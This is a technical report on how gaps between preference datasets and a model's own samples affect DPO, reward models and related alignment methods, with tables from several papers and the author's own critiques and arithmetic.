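A reward model used with best-of-N needs only one new batch of responses, because the reference policy doesn't change. In DPO and reinforcement learning, the policy changes during training, so one batch matches its samples only at the first step. Preference flow matching benefits least, because fresh samples differ in distribution from the rejected responses even when π_ref generated every pair. Most of the experiments below used DPO, so they are weaker evidence about the other methods.

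### How many candidates, and which to pair

With more than two candidates per prompt, a developer can pair the best with the worst or pick two at random. Suppose the scorer is perfect and no responses tie. In a random pair, the preferred response has an average win rate of 67% and the rejected one 33%. With the best and worst of six, the averages are 86% and 14% (author's arithmetic), and this wider gap means a noisy judge will mislabel fewer pairs.

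But each pair then requires six generations instead of two, and the data contain few middling responses. Only 18% of the selected responses fall in the middle half of the model's quality range, against 50% of fresh samples. Picking the top score also selects for the scorer's mistakes. If 1% of responses are empty answers that the scorer overrates, 2% of random pairs contain one, but 5.9% of batches of six do (author's own arithmetic for both comparisons).

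*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* drew six new responses per prompt. It ran DPO on both kinds of pair and on the dataset's own pairs, each with and without first fine-tuning on the preferred responses, for six settings in total. The starting models were Tulu 3 8B SFT and Mistral 7B Instruct. The table shows scores from the reward model ArmoRM on held-out prompts, corrected for length and multiplied by 1,000. Each DPO score is for the best of nine hyperparameter combinations, chosen on separate validation prompts.

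| Training | Tulu, Magpie-Air | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Tulu, UltraFeedback | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 151.8 | 159.8 | 129.4 | 134.8 |
| DPO, dataset's pairs | 178.0 | 177.5 | 145.5 | 137.9 |
| DPO, own best and worst | 170.6 | 177.7 | 149.3 | 148.4 |
| DPO, own random pairs | 171.6 | 179.5 | 148.9 | 144.9 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses only | 164.8 | 163.3 | 121.9 | 125.4 |
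| Fine-tuning, then DPO on dataset's pairs | 190.4 | 189.8 | 144.3 | 141.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO on own best and worst | 190.3 | 185.6 | 145.1 | 146.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO on own random pairs | 192.2 | 187.9 | 143.6 | 143.0 |

The paper reports that, contrary to popular belief, random pairs beat best-against-worst pairs "in multiple cases". In this table, random pairs score higher in all four comparisons on Magpie-Air and lower in all four on UltraFeedback. Without the length correction, they score higher in only two of the four on Magpie-Air. The differences are at most 3.5 points, and nobody repeated the training runs to measure how much the results vary. Random pairs are therefore a reasonable choice when generating responses takes a lot of compute, but there is no general reason to prefer them.

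On tasks with checkable answers, a preference pair needs one correct and one incorrect response, and the model's samples may not include both. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight samples give a usable pair only 8% of the time, and 64 samples give one 47% of the time (author's arithmetic). Drawing more samples helps, but a model can learn little from its own samples about problems it almost never solves.

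Candidates can be sampled with different decoding settings from those used in deployment. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, after early experiments with more restrictive settings gave less varied rewards and worse results. The support condition still holds because only the deployed system truncates.

### Who labels the new responses

Human labelling limits how often the loop can run. At three minutes per pair, labelling one pair for each of the 61,135 prompts in the common training version of UltraFeedback would take about 3,060 hours (author's calculation). In most of the experiments below, a model labelled the pairs.

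A reward model trained on the old pairs can score the new responses, which avoids the expense of labelling them. *Policy Optimization in RLHF* compared three methods on synthetic contextual bandits, toy problems in which a learner sees a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward. DPO used only the labelled data. The second method also trained on actions from the policy, scored by a learned reward, and the third added new situations without labels. The third did best because the learned reward generalized beyond the labelled data.

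With real text, an old reward model may not generalize to new responses. Its scores add no new information about what people prefer, so any errors it makes go into the training pairs. The fresh-pair test should therefore come first.

### How often to refresh

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model that generates responses receives the latest weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, using an answer checker for mathematics and a reward model for chat. The two mathematics columns show accuracy in percent. The chat columns show a win rate and a benchmark score, both judged by GPT-4.

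| New weights for the generator | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no DPO | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |

Even in the "never" row, the model generated the training responses itself before training began. There was no gap between the responses and the model at the start, so the lower scores must come from what changed during training. Refreshing the responses every ten steps recovered almost all of the lost performance, and for mathematics every hundred steps was enough. A longer interval is convenient because it lets the developer generate many responses in parallel.

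The size of the chat gains is less certain. With the newer GPT-4o as judge, refreshing every ten steps raised the Arena-Hard score only from 38.2 to 43.0, though refreshing at every step raised it to 50.4. All of these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model.

Repeated rounds can also weaken the KL penalty. If each round takes the previous round's model as its new π_ref, the penalty measures distance from that model and no longer from the original one. With a fixed reward, the ideal result after K rounds is

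π_K(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(K · r(x, y) / β)

which is what a single round with β/K would give. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* describes the Llama 3 models as trained this way, with several rounds of DPO at β = 0.1 and a new reference model and new samples each time. Three such rounds allow as much movement as one round at β = 0.033 (author's own arithmetic). A comparison of three rounds with one at the same β therefore mixes the benefit of fresh data with that of a weaker penalty. Lanchantin and colleagues kept π_ref fixed in some runs and updated it in others.

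Other developers collect new responses less often. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) recommends generating one batch of responses before training and mixing it with existing pairs, which avoids running a judge during training. It cites Tulu 3 as a precedent. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, the developers of Qwen3 trained first on other models' responses and then on the model's own, though with supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs.

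### Can DPO learn from responses the model would never give?

*P²-DPO* argues that resampling is necessary because, if π_ref would never generate the preferred response, that response's implicit reward goes to infinity, the gradient vanishes, and DPO learns nothing from the pair.

That is true only when the probability is exactly zero, and an untruncated language model never assigns a probability of zero. DPO's gradient weights each pair in proportion to σ(−m), where m is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. At the start of training, the policy equals π_ref, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is ½, however unlikely the responses are. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* also found that Zephyr-7B improved more from other models' responses than from its own.

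A more serious problem is that DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses. At β = 0.1, a pair has almost no influence once m reaches 5. DPO can reach that value by making the rejected response 5 × 10²¹ times less likely without making the preferred one any likelier (author's own arithmetic). *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* notes that such methods often lower the probability of both responses, and the freed probability can move to responses outside the dataset. A static dataset can't reveal this shift, but if those responses have become common, fresh sampling will include them in the next batch to be labeled. This would explain why the "never" row did worse even though it started without a gap.

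### Fine-tuning on the preferred responses first

When the model that generated a preference dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning π_ref on the preferred responses. This takes one extra training run and needs no new samples or labels.

Fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses works well in the ideal case, where it makes π_ref equal to p1, the distribution of those responses. Half of the labelled responses are preferred, so π_data = ½p0 + ½p1 whoever wrote them, where p0 is the distribution of the rejected responses. No response could then be more than twice as likely under π_ref as under π_data (author's own derivation). In practice, fine-tuning moves π_ref only part of the way to p1.

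Collecting new responses helps when the preference data and the reference model's samples differ in format. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) aligned an image-and-text model using pairs originally gathered for another family of models. DPO alone converged slowly, and fine-tuning first made training steadier. The paper's tentative explanation is that without fine-tuning, a model has to learn the format before it can learn from the preferences.

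But fine-tuning also moves the quality of the model's responses towards that of the preferred responses. In the table of six settings, fine-tuning helped in all six comparisons on Magpie-Air but in only one of six on UltraFeedback. Magpie-Air's responses came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is stronger than either starting model. UltraFeedback's responses were worse than what the starting models could write, and fine-tuning on them alone cut Tulu's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.1% to 9.8%.

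Even on Magpie-Air, much of the benefit of fine-tuning first probably came from imitating a better model rather than from closing the gap. Fine-tuning first raised Tulu's score by 12 points with the dataset's pairs and by about 20 with its own pairs, where there was no gap to close. Mistral gained 12 points with the dataset's pairs and about 8 with its own.

This repair increases the distribution shift for a map that starts from rejected responses. If π_ref became p1, a response with a win rate of 0.9 would be 9 times as likely at inference as among the training starting points, up from 5 times (author's arithmetic).

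### When the old pairs work better

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* trained each of three models for two rounds of DPO, using either UltraFeedback's responses or two of the model's own responses in each round. Only the responses differed. The prompts were the same throughout, and PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds of pair. The table shows the change in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points. The second column gives the results of the paper's boundary test, explained below.

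| Starting point | Model's share of wins against UltraFeedback | Gain from UltraFeedback pairs | Gain from own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Llama-3, after UltraFeedback pairs | 66% | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Llama-3, after own pairs | 69% | +2.3 | +10.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 40% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr, after UltraFeedback pairs | 66% | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr, after own pairs | 58% | +8.5 | +5.5 |
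| Phi-2 | 23% | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Phi-2, after UltraFeedback pairs | 25% | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Phi-2, after own pairs | 23% | +1.5 | +1.3 |

In the first round, Llama-3's own pairs were three times as effective as UltraFeedback's, while Zephyr's were 0.4 times as effective. The paper explains this with two stages of alignment. In the preference injection stage, the model seldom writes good responses, so it learns little from comparing its own and more from varied responses by other models. In the preference fine-tuning stage, it can already write good responses and benefits more from comparing high-quality ones. Zephyr moved from the first stage to the second after one round on UltraFeedback. Training on UltraFeedback first and its own pairs second brought it to 33.3%, against 19.2% for two rounds on its own pairs.

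The boundary test decides which stage a model is in:

1. For each of 2,000 prompts, take two fresh responses from the model and two from the dataset.
2. Have the preference model compare each fresh response with each dataset response.
3. If the dataset's responses win more often, train on the dataset. Otherwise, train on fresh responses.

The paper defines its score as the share of comparisons that the dataset's responses win, but its table gives the values as the model's share, and only that reading fits the algorithm. With 2,000 prompts, the sampling error is at most about one percentage point (author's calculation), and the test takes an estimated 3.2% of one training epoch.

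The theory behind the test is weak. It treats two distributions as identical whenever they rank all responses in the same order, but probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) give the same ranking. In practice, the test checks whether the dataset's responses are better than the model's own, which is sensible to check even without the theory.

Across these three models and two more, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test picked the better data in 14 of 15 cases, though three of those rest on differences of half a point or less. The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own pairs. With another alignment method, SLiC-HF, the test was right in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, it recommended Llama-3's own pairs after a round on UltraFeedback, and the win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%. The result also depends on the preference model used as the judge, so a biased one can lead a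 developer to choose the wrong data.

### Is it the source, or the quality?

To separate the source of the data from its other properties, the same paper trained Zephyr on pairs of responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which are off-policy for Zephyr. These responses are better than UltraFeedback's, winning 58.8% of comparisons with its preferred ones, but less diverse by the paper's measure. Training the original Zephyr on these pairs raised its win rate by 5.4 points, almost the same as training on its own pairs (5.6) and far less than training on UltraFeedback (12.7). After Zephyr had been trained for a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama pairs raised its win rate by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for UltraFeedback and 12.5 for Zephyr's own pairs.

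The paper concludes that diversity matters in the first stage and quality in the second. The evidence for diversity is weak because the paper measures it only as the difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses. UltraFeedback's pairs are also more likely than two samples from a single model to combine a strong model's answer with a much weaker one, so Zephyr may simply have learned from larger differences in quality.

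The second round does suggest that the source of the responses matters. Zephyr's responses were still slightly worse than Llama-3's by then, with a win rate of 20.8% against 24.6%, but they improved Zephyr by four points more than Llama-3's did.

Relative quality also explains most of the results in the table of six settings. On UltraFeedback, whose responses were worse than the starting models' own, fresh pairs beat the dataset's. On Magpie-Air, whose responses were better, the dataset's pairs beat Tulu's own by six points or more and were about equal to Mistral's. The UltraFeedback result is weaker evidence because ArmoRM both labelled the fresh pairs and scored the results, while the dataset's pairs kept their GPT-4 labels.

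The best choice of responses also depends on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In tests of its own method, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* found that Tulu's own samples did better than Magpie-Air's when β was large, and that Magpie-Air's did best when β was very small. A large β keeps the trained model close to the reference model, so examples of very different answers help it less.

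### Mixing old and new pairs

*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compares dataset pairs, the model's own pairs and an equal mixture of the two, keeping the total number of pairs the same. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Model and dataset | Before DPO | Dataset pairs | Own pairs | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, UltraFeedback | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
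| Tulu 3 8B SFT, HelpSteer2 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The mixture won all four comparisons and had the best average on eight other benchmarks each time. The abstract gives an average gain of 6.03 points over the single sources, but that figure matches only the two Tulu runs. The average gain is 3.0 points for the Llama runs and 4.5 over all four (author's own arithmetic).

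Li and Khashabi suggest that the two sources suit different tasks. With Llama, pairs of the model's own responses did better than dataset pairs by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, but worse by 2.9 on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. The results for open-ended tasks could easily be noise, because AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts. In a category with 100 of them, a win rate near 25% has a standard error of about four points (this report's calculation).

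Mixing in responses from the reference model also limits the gap. If they make up a fraction λ of the data, the density ratio of the reference model to the mixture is at most 1/λ, so it is at most two when they make up half.

How responses from different sources are combined also matters. *More is Less* (2025) studied training models to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Models trained only on their own responses were consistently safer than those trained on responses from several sources. The worst results came from automatically treating a stronger model's answer as the preferred one. When the two responses in a pair came from different sources, the training loss fell quickly but the models were unsafe, probably because they had learned to recognize the source. Scores on general tasks differed little. It is therefore safer to mix pairs whose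 two responses share a source than to pair an outside answer with one of the model's own.

*CroCo* (2026) found that cross-lingual training worked clearly better when a model trained on its own responses. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings with its own responses. With responses from the smaller model aya-3B, its scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the responses and not to their quality, but this comparison can't separate the two, since aya-3B is a third of the size and may also write worse answers.

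### A decision rule

The thresholds in steps 2 to 4 are the author's interpretation of the 15 DPO cases in the boundary-test experiments. Those cases all used small models and a single dataset, so the thresholds are only a starting point.

1. **Run the boundary test** with a judge that agrees well with people on the model's own responses.
2. **Keep the old pairs for the first round if the model wins less than half of the comparisons.** The dataset's pairs did better in all ten such cases. Run the test again after the round, because one round was enough to change the answer for Zephyr.
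3. **Resample if the model wins more than about 60%.** Its own pairs did better in all four such cases. The SLiC-HF collapse is a reason to keep the earlier checkpoint and compare results before replacing it.
4. **Mix complete pairs in equal shares if the result falls in between.** The only such case favoured the old pairs, but the mixture won in all four of Li and Khashabi's comparisons. It is also a sensible choice when the prompts range from mathematics to creative writing.
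5. **Use the model's own pairs for safety training,** whatever the test shows. This rests on *More is Less* alone.
6. **Fine-tune on the preferred responses first only if they are better than the model's own.** This helped on Magpie-Air and mostly did harm on UltraFeedback. Skip it for a map that starts from rejected responses.
7. **Refresh during training if an automatic judge is reliable on the new responses.** Every 10 steps was enough for chat and every 100 for mathematics, in experiments on one model. If people have to do the labelling, collect one batch per round.
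8. **For a reward model used with best-of-N, add at least one batch of fresh pairs** if the test on fresh pairs showed a loss of accuracy. Here the reason is theoretical, since none of these experiments compared old and new pairs for best-of-N. The old pairs can stay in the training set, because even an equal mixture keeps the density ratio at or below two.

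## Correcting for the gap with the data already collected

Collecting new labels is slow and expensive, and sometimes the original annotators are no longer available. Several methods therefore keep the old preference pairs and change how training uses them.

All of these methods are limited by what the old pairs cover. In the earlier example, the model sometimes calls a search tool, but the preference data contain no tool calls. Two groups of users could agree about every response in the data even though only one group wants tool calls. Both groups would produce the same dataset, so a method that uses only the dataset must train the same model for both. To fit either group's preferences, the method needs an assumption about how preferences generalize from ordinary responses to tool calls.

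| Repair | Gap it addresses | Support condition |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Labelled responses and inference samples follow different distributions | supp(inference source) ⊆ supp(π_data) |
| Clipped reference margin | π_ref favours the rejected response | supp(π_data) ⊆ supp(π_ref) |
| Training without a reference | The data differ from what π_ref produces, and the developer wants outputs like the data | None on π_ref |
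| Robust objective | A shift of limited size but unknown form | supp(inference source) ⊆ supp(π_data) |
| Reward distillation | DPO's loss ignores unlabelled responses | supp(π_ref) ⊆ supp(π_data), for the reward model that supplies the targets |
| Reward model that reads hidden states | The policy changes during reinforcement learning | The same as for any reward model |

### Weighting each pair by two density ratios

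A reward model has to be accurate on pairs from the inference source P, but its training pairs come from π_data. If the two responses in a pair are independent draws, a labelled pair occurs with a probability proportional to

p(x) · π_data(y_w | x) · π_data(y_l | x) · Pr(y_w ≻ y_l | x)

where p(x) is the probability of the prompt. For a pair from the inference source, P replaces π_data in both places. Dividing the second expression by the first cancels the prompt and the label, and leaves one density ratio for each response. With ρ = P/π_data, the weighted loss is

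−E_data[ρ(x, y_w) · ρ(x, y_l) · log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

To correct for the gap, each response gets a ratio, its probability at inference divided by its probability in the data, and each pair is weighted by the product of its two ratios. In expectation, the weighted loss equals the ordinary loss on pairs from P, the distribution at inference. For example, if the preferred response is twice as likely at inference as in the data, and the rejected one three times as likely, the pair counts six times. Weighting by the preferred response alone would leave the rejected responses in the proportions found in the data.

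The cancellation requires independent draws and the same prompts and annotators on both sides. Pairs made from the best and worst of 16 samples are not drawn independently, and neither are the OLMo pairs, whose labels depend only on which model wrote each answer. Weighting the OLMo pairs correctly would require a ratio for the whole pair.

Large weights are the main practical problem. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound for the weighted reward model that is proportional to W, the largest weight of any pair. To keep the bound constant, the number of pairs has to grow with W². If no response is more than four times as likely at inference as in the data, W can reach 16, which would require 256 times as many pairs (this report's calculation). This is a worst case, but it explains why nobody uses raw weights on long text.

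### Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), the method that Ackermann and colleagues propose, applies these weights during reinforcement learning. It assumes that the SFT model wrote all the labelled responses, and it works in stages:

1. Train a reward model on the labelled pairs, and train the policy against it on 100,000 samples.
2. Compute the probability of every labelled response under the current policy and under the SFT model, and use the ratios as weights.
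3. Retrain the reward model on the same pairs with these weights.
4. Continue training the policy, with the KL penalty now measured from the policy at the start of this stage.

Raw weights worked in a small demonstration. The responses were points in a square, and the reward model was a network with four hidden units, too small to fit the true reward everywhere. Ordinary PPO stagnated because the reward model was accurate only near the starting policy. With reweighting, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages.

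In the language-model experiments, a large reward model replaced human annotators, both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. The table gives win rates in percent against the datasets' reference responses.

| Task and model | DPO | WPO | PPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 47.0 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
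| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO instead of PPO) | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

Three stages of OCRM beat ordinary reinforcement learning in every row, by 3 to 28 points. Only the first row averages several random seeds. The gain also held with GPT-4.1 nano as annotator and judge, where the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Two retrainings lengthened a run only modestly, from 549 to 653 minutes.

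It is much less clear that the weights caused the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues make the weights less extreme with two settings, η = 0.001 and α = 0.9. If ρ now stands for the ratio of a whole pair, its weight becomes

(ρ / (α + (1 − α)ρ))^η

With these settings, no pair can have a weight above 1.0023. A pair's weight falls to one half only if the pair is about 10³⁰¹ times less likely under the current policy than under the SFT model. A pair that is e²⁰⁰ times less likely still has a weight of 0.82 (author's own arithmetic). The weighted dataset therefore differs little from the unweighted one. Ackermann and colleagues compare η = 0.001 to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios in a 106-token response, but the geometric mean would require an η of about 0.01.

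Their ablation supports this. On one seed of the summarization task, PPO reached a win rate of 59.6%. Changing the KL penalty's reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The new KL reference therefore accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained with two stages, and the remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between seeds. Stronger weighting did not help either. In another set of runs, win rates for η between 0.001 and 0.03 ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend.

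A weaker penalty alone doesn't explain the gain, because Ackermann and colleagues also varied β in ordinary PPO, and no value matched their method. The experiments lack a run that retrains the reward model and moves the KL reference in the same way but gives every pair a weight of 1. Without that run, OCRM is a promising training schedule with a sound derivation, but its language-model results are weak evidence for importance weighting.

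The method also needs the probability of every labelled response under the model that wrote it. This requirement rules out UltraFeedback but not the OLMo data, whose generators have public weights. Where these probabilities are unavailable, the odds from a classifier could replace the exact ratios, though none of the experiments here tested this.

Ackermann and colleagues also tried generating new responses and inferring preference labels from agreement among them. Their method draws ten responses to each prompt from the trained policy and groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group has at least four members, the method treats a response from it as preferred over a response from another group. This did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons. Agreement among a model's own samples is reasonable evidence that a factual answer is correct, but weak evidence about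 which of several different summaries is best.

### When the weight leaves out the data distribution

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) multiplies DPO's loss by the product of the current policy's probabilities for the two responses, π(y_w | x) · π(y_l | x), but doesn't divide by π_data. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this corrects the shift only if the labelled responses came from a uniform distribution, and no useful language model's distribution is close to uniform.

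If the policy gives response A a probability of 2% and response B a probability of 1%, while their probabilities in the data are 4% and 0.1%, the correct ratios are 0.5 and 10. B should therefore count 20 times as much as A, but WPO counts A twice as much as B (author's own arithmetic). Even when the policy and the data follow the same distribution and need no correction, the plain WPO weight favours the most likely responses. The weighted data then follow the square of the policy's probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1.

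The publicly available version divides out response length, which makes the weights less extreme but still leaves π_data out. Ackermann and colleagues used that version and write that it consistently improved on DPO in their experiments, but in the six rows above, WPO did better than DPO in three and worse in the other three, including both chat tasks. A developer can compute the weights for any dataset, which makes the method attractive, but they are best understood as a preference for data to which the model assigns high probability.

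*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* does use a ratio. Its method, IS-DPO, weights each pair in DPO's loss by

min( π(y_w | x) · π(y_l | x) / (π_ref(y_w | x) · π_ref(y_l | x)), ε )

where ε caps the weight. (The paper prints "max" in place of "min", but its text describes a cap.) The paper's argument starts from a weakness in DPO's restraint on the policy. Write d for the difference between the two log-ratios, log(π/π_ref), of the preferred and the rejected response. Near the start of training, DPO's loss is approximately

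log 2 − βd/2 + β²d²/8

The middle term favors a larger difference, and the squared term limits it. When the pairs are samples from the current policy, the squared term pushes the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty. On old pairs, it limits the policy only on the responses in the dataset, so probability can shift to other responses without raising the loss. The weights restore the average over the current policy's samples if π and π_ref have the same support. Training has to treat the weights as constants, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by making both responses less likely.

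IS-DPO's importance weights have π_ref in the denominator, so the correction is exact only if the pairs were sampled from π_ref. At the first training step, π equals π_ref, so every weight is 1 regardless of where the data came from. IS-DPO therefore corrects for the policy's movement during training but not for any gap that existed before it. This limitation matters for UltraFeedback, one of the datasets in the paper's experiments.

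With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, IS-DPO won 74.0% of GPT-4's comparisons with the preferred responses, against 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, after training on UltraFeedback, χPO scored 6.9%, IS-DPO 6.3% and DPO 5.8%. IS-DPO had a clearer benefit on summaries with a weak penalty (β = 0.01), where it kept its quality while DPO and most of the other methods peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then got worse.

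This stability may arise because the weights shrink during training. Over exact samples from π_ref, the uncapped weights should average 1 throughout. In the paper's runs the average ratio fell, which suggests that the policy was moving probability to responses the dataset did not contain. Smaller weights on the old pairs mean smaller updates, so training more or less stops by itself. The paper calls this implicit early stopping and regards it as a benefit. It is useful, but the model still hasn't learned anything about its new responses.

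### Less variance in exchange for bias

Three common methods reduce large weights. Clipping replaces ρ with min(ρ, c). Flattening replaces it with ρ^η, where η is between 0 and 1. Relative weighting compares P with a mixture of the two distributions, which gives ρ/(α + (1 − α)ρ) and never exceeds 1/(1 − α). All three make the weights more equal, so that a few pairs no longer dominate training, but they also move the weighted data back towards the original data.

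The 10,000 pairs from the measurement section illustrate the trade-off. A tenth of them have a ratio of 5.5, and the rest have a ratio of 0.5. All the figures in this table are this report's own calculations.

| Weights | Share of the total weight on the high-ratio pairs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ratios | 55% | 3,080 |
| Clipped at 2 | 31% | 6,760 |
| Flattened, η = 0.5 | 27% | 7,590 |
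| Relative, α = 0.5 | 22% | 8,620 |
| Flattened, η = 0.001 | 10.02% | About 10,000 |
| None | 10% | 10,000 |

Clipping at 2 doubles the effective sample size but gives up more than half of the correction. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how badly the reward model does on the high-ratio pairs, so the best clipping level is the one that gives the lowest error on a labelled set of fresh pairs. In the IS-DPO experiments, the best cap for a whole pair was ε = e, or about 2.7. A higher cap let a few pairs dominate, while a lower one kept the policy too close to its starting point.

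Takahashi and colleagues build a relative ratio into the training objective, which aims to make the policy match the preferred marginal p1. For T = log(π/π_ref), the loss is (1 + α) log(1 + e^T) − T on a preferred response and (1 − α) log(1 + e^T) on a rejected one. The loss stops pushing up the probability of a preferred response once the policy makes it 1/α times as likely as π_ref does, which limits how far any single example can move the policy.

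On a version of UltraFeedback with only one labelled response per prompt, this brought an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a length-controlled win rate of 17.3%, against 15.7% for an earlier method based on the unbounded ratio. On a second dataset, with both a preferred and a rejected response for every prompt, the two methods performed equally well. These results concern stable training more than distribution shift. The derivation assumes that π_ref is exactly a mixture of the preferred and rejected distributions, which means there is no gap between the pooled data and the reference policy. Data from other models violate this assumption.

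### When the reference prefers the rejected response

Another group of repairs leaves the data alone and changes how DPO uses π_ref. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, define two margins:

Δ_θ = log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)

Δ_ref = log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)

DPO weights its update on a pair by σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)). If π_ref favours the rejected response, Δ_ref is negative, and the weight begins to shrink as soon as the policy favours that response less than π_ref does. The policy may still give the rejected response the higher probability. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. Their method, HyPO, changes one term in the loss:

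Δ_θ − Δ_ref becomes Δ_θ − max(0, Δ_ref)

Suppose that Δ_ref = −2 and Δ_θ = −1. At β = 1, DPO's weight is σ(−1) = 0.27 and HyPO's is σ(1) = 0.73. At β = 0.1, a more common setting, the weights are 0.475 and 0.525, so switching from DPO to HyPO hardly matters for this pair. It would matter for a pair with margins ten times as large, where the weights are again 0.27 and 0.73 (author's own arithmetic). Margins of that size are common in long responses because margins add up over hundreds of tokens.

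Yuan and colleagues measured Δ_ref on UltraFeedback under three versions of Llama-3-8B. Even under the strongest, which had already gone through preference alignment, about 45% of pairs had a negative margin, so a better reference model reduces the problem without removing it. They report that HyPO, which needs no extra computation, achieved an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, for base and instruction-tuned versions of two model families. At that rate, a DPO score of 20% would rise to about 28%.

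However, a negative Δ_θ does not always make the policy "wrong". If annotators choose the preferred response in the same pair 73% of the time, the reward difference is one point. At β = 1, the best policy under the KL-penalized objective then has Δ_θ − Δ_ref = 1, so Δ_θ = −1, and this is the policy DPO is meant to find. HyPO would continue to Δ_θ = 1, where the preferred response is 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one (author's own arithmetic). It has a different target because it does not penalize overturning the reference model's ranking up to the point where the two responses are equally likely.

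That may well be a better target when π_ref is a weak model and the labels are reliable. But the margin can also be negative just because the preferred response is longer. Total log-probability falls with length, and there is no reason to expect a good long answer to have a higher probability per token than a mediocre short one. Yuan and colleagues say that their change also works with log-probabilities averaged over tokens, which would correct for length.

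HyPO doesn't add missing responses or correct the proportions of those in the dataset. It also removes part of the reference's restraining effect, specifically on pairs that are surprising under π_ref, and pairs from other models are more likely to be surprising.

### Dropping the reference for images

In *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*, Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026) remove π_ref. They work with diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. They use "reference mismatch" to mean the divergence between the preference data and the initial reference model, and they estimate this divergence from the similarity of image embeddings.

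Let u_w and u_l be the model's squared errors in predicting the noise added to the preferred and to the rejected image. The method, MaPO, minimizes

u_w − (1/β) · log σ(φ(u_w) − φ(u_l)), where φ(u) = (u / (e^u − 1))^β

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images, which moves the generator towards the data. The second term pushes the error on the preferred image below the error on the rejected one. Since φ stays between 0 and 1, training can't lower the loss without limit by making the rejected image ever less likely, as it can with DPO.

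Hong and colleagues tried MaPO on five tasks with Stable Diffusion XL. The table orders the tasks from the smallest mismatch to the largest.

| Task | Compared with | Result for MaPO |
|---|---|---|
| General preferences | Diffusion-DPO | Aesthetic score 6.34 against 6.03, level on two preference scores |
| Images of an under-represented culture | Diffusion-DPO | About level, but faster improvement with more data |
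| Safe images | Diffusion-DPO | Clear lead |
| Cartoon style | Diffusion-DPO | Largest lead |
| Pictures of one particular object or pet | DCO, a specialized method that keeps a reference | Match to the prompt 73.6 against 70.5, match to the subject 89.5 against 89.1 |

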